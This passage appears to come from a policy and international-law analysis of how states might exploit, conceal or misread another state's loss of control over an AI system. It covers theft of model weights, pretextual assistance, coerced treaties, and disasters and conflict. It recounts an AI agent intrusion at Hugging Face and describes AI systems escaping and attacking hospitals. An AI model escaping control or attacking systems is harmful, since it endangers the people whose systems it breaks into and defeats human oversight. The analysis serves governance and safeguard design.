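| Attacking or seizing territory | A rival moves troops into a disputed area | The ban on aggression | Enforcement |

### Theft of secrets

No treaty generally prohibits espionage in peacetime, and most governments that can spy do. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* concludes that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the method may be. An agent who broke into A's data centre in person would violate A's sovereignty, but governments disagree about whether one who copied the weights from abroad and damaged nothing would also violate it. A can prosecute spies it catches, but it rarely catches those who work from their own country.

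States have used accidents to spy on their rivals before. When the Soviet submarine K-129 sank in the Pacific in 1968, the Soviet navy could not find it, but the United States did. In 1974 the CIA raised part of the wreck with a ship supposedly built for deep-sea mining. An AI company in trouble would be an easier target, because a thief can copy model weights without removing them. The weights may also be more valuable than the submarine was. Delaney points out that a lagging state may never fall far behind if it can keep stealing the leader's unsecured weights.

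Some secrets, such as a state's legal advice, have special protection. Timor-Leste accused Australia of having bugged its cabinet office in 2004, during negotiations between the two over undersea gas. In 2013 Australian agents seized papers from the Canberra office of a lawyer working for Timor-Leste on the resulting arbitration. The International Court of Justice ordered Australia in March 2014 to keep the papers sealed and to stop interfering with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. The order did not declare spying unlawful. It might help A protect its legal advice about B's claims, but it would not help the company protect its model.

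### Help as a pretext

In October 1983 the United States invaded Grenada after a violent coup. It said it was rescuing American medical students, that neighbouring states had asked it to act, and that the island's governor-general had invited it. American troops evacuated the students but also removed the government. The UN General Assembly deplored the invasion by 108 votes to 9.

A state could do something similar in an AI emergency, but less visibly. A's consent covers only the work it agreed to, so a foreign team that left a hidden entry point in A's network would commit a wrongful act. But A might not discover it, because the search would fall to the same engineers whose inability to cope led A to invite the team. If A's government were divided, a rival might also get its invitation from the friendliest faction.

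B is exposed too, because a foreign team restoring its hospitals would see patient records and perhaps the passwords to other government systems. Cameron notes in *The five-day gap* that Hugging Face kept the attack data and credentials inside its own environment by investigating the July 2026 intrusion with a model on its own machines. B could insist that its helpers work the same way.

### Concessions from a state in distress

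In September 1940, with Germany threatening to invade, Britain gave the United States 99-year rights to build bases in Newfoundland, Bermuda and the Caribbean in return for 50 old destroyers. The terms were hard, but the agreement was valid because the United States was not the one threatening Britain.

Under Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. At the conference that drafted the Convention, a group of developing countries wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure too. Western governments objected that this would make too many treaties uncertain. The conference settled for a separate declaration that condemned such pressure but did not make the resulting treaties void.

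A state that claims it was forced into a treaty needs evidence. Iceland said it had accepted a 1961 fisheries agreement while the British navy was using force to oppose its fishing limits. In 1973 the International Court of Justice agreed that a treaty concluded under the threat of force is void, but it would not act on a vague accusation.

Article 52 would not help A if a neighbour refused to send engineers until A signed away a border claim. No state has a general duty to send help, so refusing it is not a threat of force. A would have a stronger case under Article 49, on fraud, if the neighbour had lied about what its engineers could do.

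A could also exploit B by offering to deal first with the machines attacking hospitals, but only if B gave up its claim to compensation. Under Article 45 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state loses a claim that it has validly waived. B could reply that A already owed it reasonable efforts to stop the attack and was demanding a concession for something it had to do anyway. This is a good argument against the waiver, but it does not come from Article 52, and B might have to sign before it could find a court to hear it.

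### Attack while the victim is distracted

The law is clearest about aggression, the gravest kind of exploitation. The General Assembly's 1974 definition includes invasion, bombardment, blockade and annexation. It says that no political, economic or military consideration can justify aggression, and that states may not recognise territory taken in this way. A rival therefore could not use A's failure to control its AI system to justify taking an island.

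Enforcement is less certain. Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980, when Iran's revolution had left its army short of officers and its government isolated. Six days later the Security Council called on both sides to stop using force, but it did not name an aggressor or tell Iraq to withdraw. The International Criminal Court can now prosecute leaders for aggression, but it cannot prosecute leaders of non-member states unless the Council refers the case.

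### Whether states exploit disasters

The most direct test of whether states exploit a neighbour's emergency uses wars in ancient Korea. Jun and Sethi (2021), in *Extreme weather events and military conflict over seven centuries in ancient Korea*, matched records of extreme weather with wars among the peninsula's three kingdoms between 18 BCE and 660 CE. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, weather shocks were far more likely to lead to an opportunistic invasion of the stricken kingdom than to a "desperate" attack by it, and food shortage was a critical weakness.

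Modern rivals also enter military disputes sooner after disasters, but perhaps for a different reason. Lee, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Disasters and the Dynamics of Interstate Rivalry*, studied pairs of rival states from 1900 to 2010 and found that sudden disasters shortened the time between their military disputes. They attribute this mainly to leaders using aggressive foreign policy to distract the public from a poor disaster response. The effect was most common where the rivals had serious internal strife and several other rivalries. If they are right, the danger comes partly from the stricken state. A's government might, for example, accuse a foreign power of sabotaging the laboratory to distract from its own poor response.

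Other research finds that disasters have no general effect on armed conflict. *Does disaster contribute to armed conflict*, which compared countries between 1990 and 2017, found no direct, statistically significant relation between the two. *Multi-method evidence for when and how climate-related disasters contribute to armed conflict* (2020) found a higher risk only in certain settings, such as populous, poor countries that exclude some ethnic groups from power, and the main reason was that disasters created opportunities to fight. *Rise or Recede* followed 21 armed conflicts after climate-related disasters. Six escalated, seven calmed down and eight did not change. Fighting tended to escalate when the disaster shifted the balance of power and one side, usually the rebels, could exploit the shift. It declined when the disaster weakened one side and the other could not take advantage.

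Disasters can bring enemies together. India helped Pakistan after the 2005 earthquake, and China offered to help Taiwan after Taiwan's 2024 earthquake. Ide, Hayes and colleagues argue in *De-escalation and Diplomacy* (2025) that disasters can reduce the risk of conflict in the Indo-Pacific, at least temporarily. Feldman, Lutmar and Mandler think in *Masks Down* (2024) that natural disasters have this potential partly because nobody is to blame for them. That reason applies poorly to a loss of AI control, because B would blame A from the start.

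### What states did during COVID-19

*The Effect of the Covid-19 Pandemic on Global Armed Conflict* (Mehrl and Thurner, 2021) compared the weekly number of battles in each country before and after the virus arrived, up to April 2020. The global effect was close to zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 fewer battles a week to 2 more. Lockdowns had no clear global effect either, but battles in the Middle East rose by about 20 a week per country after lockdowns. Journalists could report less during lockdowns, so some apparent declines may not be real.

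The geographer Tobias Ide examined nine countries with existing armed conflicts and found that fighting intensified in five and eased in four during the coronavirus pandemic. Where it intensified, rebels were often exploiting governments that were busy with the virus, according to the University of Melbourne's *Coronavirus escalated armed conflicts in several war-torn countries*.

Both of these studies deal largely with civil wars. *The effects of COVID-19 on domestic and international security*, by Topping, Hosny and colleagues, counts three armed conflicts between states in 2020, one more than in 2019. One was Azerbaijan's war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, which began that September. The two countries had disputed the region for decades, so the timing does not show that the pandemic caused the war. Topping and colleagues also report evidence that India and Pakistan both exploited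 the pandemic in Kashmir. Pakistan increased its support for insurgents to put pressure on India, and India's army cracked down while the public was preoccupied.

Observers disagreed about China's behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic. China pressed its claims in the South China Sea, and its troops fought a deadly clash with Indian soldiers in June 2020. War on the Rocks described this as a continuation of an older habit of exploiting other states' weakness and distraction. World Politics Review ran an article titled *China's Aggression Amid the Pandemic Has Little to Do With COVID-19*. *China's Inopportune Pandemic Assertiveness* calls the policy a strategic blunder because it wasted the goodwill China had earned with medical aid. The Pacific Forum version of that article adds that the policy strained relations with Japan and India and pushed Taiwan closer to the United States.

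There is clearer evidence that states used the COVID-19 pandemic as an opportunity for theft than for war. In July 2020 the American, British and Canadian authorities accused state-backed hackers of attacking institutions developing vaccines. Topping and colleagues also cite a 50 per cent rise in cyberattacks on pharmaceutical companies, though that figure includes attacks by ordinary criminals.

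### How far this evidence applies to AI

Together, the studies suggest that most disasters do not lead to attacks by other states, and that exploitation is most likely where a rivalry already exists and the rival has the means. A loss of AI control could be easier to exploit than the pandemic was, because COVID-19 weakened nearly every government at once, whereas A's rivals might be unaffected, like the rivals of a Korean kingdom whose harvest had failed. But if A is a nuclear power, few states would dare to invade it, even while it was occupied with the emergency.

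The research also counts battles and military disputes, so its data would not include what A has most reason to fear, a spy copying a model. The victim may never notice the copying. The attacks on vaccine developers are therefore better evidence about AI than any of the statistics on war, even though there are only a handful of cases.

States may also act before anything goes wrong. *Expecting the Unexpected* uses a game-theoretic model to show that an expected disaster can cause conflict if states think it will shift the balance of power. A state that expects to be weaker afterwards might prefer to fight now, because its rival cannot credibly promise restraint later. Similar reasoning underlies Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposal to deter rivals' AI projects by threatening sabotage.

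### Why A might not warn anyone

On day 1, A's government can warn other states or keep quiet. If it warns them, it bears the expected loss from exploitation (E) and the trade bans, claims and embarrassment that follow an honest report (R). If it keeps quiet, it bears the extra damage at home from getting help late (D). It also risks discovery, with probability p, and would then pay a penalty P, which includes everything in R and the cost of having lied. A government that cares only about its own costs will warn others if

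E + R < D + pP.

The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units.

| Cost to A | If it warns | If it keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation: a 20 per cent chance of losing secrets worth 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Bans, claims and embarrassment | 15 | 0 |
| Extra damage at home | 0 | 10 |
| Discovery: a 50 per cent chance of a penalty of 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 35 | 30 |

Here A keeps quiet. If safeguards halved the risk of theft, warning would cost 25 and A would speak up. It would also speak up if it were sure that others would find out, because silence would then cost 50. The table includes harm to B's patients only as compensation A might have to pay, so a rational choice for A can still be disastrous for B.

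Embarrassment may matter more than the example suggests. In a draft paper, Grossman (2024) argues that leaders decide whether to seek aid partly by how competent it will make them look to powerful donors. Asking for help after an earthquake looks competent, because nobody could have prevented it. Asking for help in a drought reveals that the government let suffering build up, so leaders have a reason to conceal that suffering. An AI system can escape as suddenly as an earthquake strikes, but people will ask why the government allowed the conditions for it, as they would after a drought.

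Russia faced a similar choice twice. When the submarine *Kursk* sank in August 2000, Russia took four days to accept British and Norwegian help, a delay many observers blamed on its concern for naval secrets. All 118 men on board died, though most or all of them would probably have died even with immediate help. When cables trapped a small Russian submarine off Kamchatka in August 2005, Russia asked for help within about a day. A British underwater robot cut it free, and all seven men survived.

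A can also reduce E by limiting what it tells B. B needs to know which addresses to block and which software flaw to repair, but not that the company's security team can no longer monitor half its own network.

### Attacks disguised as accidents

The rules on attribution give a state a reason to disguise an attack as a loss of control. A state is responsible for an attack by its military, but when a private company loses control of a system, the state is responsible at most for its own carelessness. A government that planned to attack another state's hospitals could therefore make the software appear to have escaped from a friendly company, then express regret and offer to help.

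States have used similar disguises. NotPetya, which spread in June 2017, looked like criminal ransomware, but it destroyed data beyond recovery, even for victims who paid. The American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military eight months later. A third state could also frame A. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code that pointed to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian officers. Delaney lists hiring local criminals to cut a data centre's cables as one way to attack an AI project. If a foreign agent disabled the company's safety controls through sabotage of that kind, B would blame A for an attack that A had not made, and A might sincerely call it an accident.

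B could look for signs that A has really lost control. A government in that position has reason to hand over logs, let outsiders check them and protect its own hospitals from the system. If the software spared every computer in A, B should be suspicious. Damage inside A would prove little, since NotPetya, the 2017 cyberattack that the US and UK attributed to Russia, also damaged Russian companies.

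### Accidents mistaken for attacks

Cameron recounts that Hugging Face believed it was under criminal attack for the five days between its disclosure on 16 July 2026 and OpenAI's announcement. It had logged more than 17,000 events. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, suspected a leading AI laboratory because the intruder was so skilled, but the company could not confirm this. In an interview with Hendrix (2026) for *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations said he had expected the first such attack to come from criminals.

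This mistake did little damage because a company that suspects criminals calls the police, but a government that suspects another government has more dangerous options. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry that week, Chinese officials would have seen a highly skilled intrusion from American machines and would naturally have suspected an American intelligence operation. Nguyen, who worked on cyber discussions between the two countries for more than a decade, told Hendrix that trust had been low from the beginning.

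India and Pakistan faced a comparable situation in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan announced the incident the next day and did not retaliate, but India took two days to admit the mistake. A warning can also fail to reach the people who need it. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket that it launched in January 1995, but the Russian radar crews were never told. They reported a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin opened the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear strike.

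In *Oil Platforms* the Court judged the need for force by an objective standard, so an honest but mistaken belief that A had attacked would probably not make B's strike lawful. Cameron notes that a victim may have to make legally important decisions, such as whom to notify, before it can identify the attacker. Until B knows more, it should prefer steps that are lawful whatever the explanation, such as disconnecting its hospitals.

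### Safeguards

A country that has lost control of an AI might admit engineers from a neutral state, such as Switzerland or Singapore, when it would refuse a rival's. Submarine rescue offers a partial model. After the *Kursk* disaster, NATO set up an office that matches a submarine in distress with the nearest suitable rescue equipment, and states outside the alliance can use it too. A similar office for AI, run by a neutral state, could pass the country's warning to its rival without revealing all the information behind it. But few neutral countries have people who understand the most advanced models, and such an office would attract spies. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers who had parked outside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague with equipment for hacking its network.

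**Confidentiality terms.** A confidentiality clause like the one in the nuclear Assistance Convention would give A a legal remedy if a helping state copied its secrets. No general rule forbids spying, so without such a clause A may have no claim against a state that merely copied them. If the state had promised confidentiality, it would be breaking an obligation, and A could demand compensation or take countermeasures. The clause cannot bring back stolen weights, and A would still have to detect the theft, so it should keep the weights on machines that the helpers cannot reach.

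A fixed end date for access works well against a foreign team that wants to stay, because everyone can see when it has overstayed. It does little to prevent theft, which may take minutes. Limits on where the team can go and what it can do are more useful against theft. Russia let the Norwegian divers work on the rear escape hatch of the *Kursk* but kept them away from the rest of the submarine.

A general pledge among states not to exploit the emergency would be easy to make and to ignore. In March 2020 the UN secretary-general called for a global ceasefire so that governments could fight COVID-19. More than 170 member states had endorsed the appeal by June, according to *When Covid‐19 meets conflict*. But Mehrl and Thurner note that few ceasefires followed and that combatants soon broke some of them.

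A narrower pledge between the United States and China had mixed results. In September 2015 the two governments promised not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in Chinese intrusions, but the fall had begun in 2014, before the pledge. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge. It also did not cover spying for national security, and a government would probably describe the theft of an advanced model that way.

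India and Pakistan have done better with a pledge about specific places. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites every January, even in years of open hostility. States could likewise promise not to enter, copy from or attack listed systems that A was using to contain the emergency. Spies could use the list to find targets, so it should name the emergency networks and leave out the servers that hold the weights.

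Such a promise could be legally binding even without a treaty. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly declaring that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. If A's main rivals declared on day 1, in equally clear terms, that they would not use the emergency to steal from A or move troops, A could hold them to it. A would find out quickly if they moved troops, but it might never learn that they had stolen the model.
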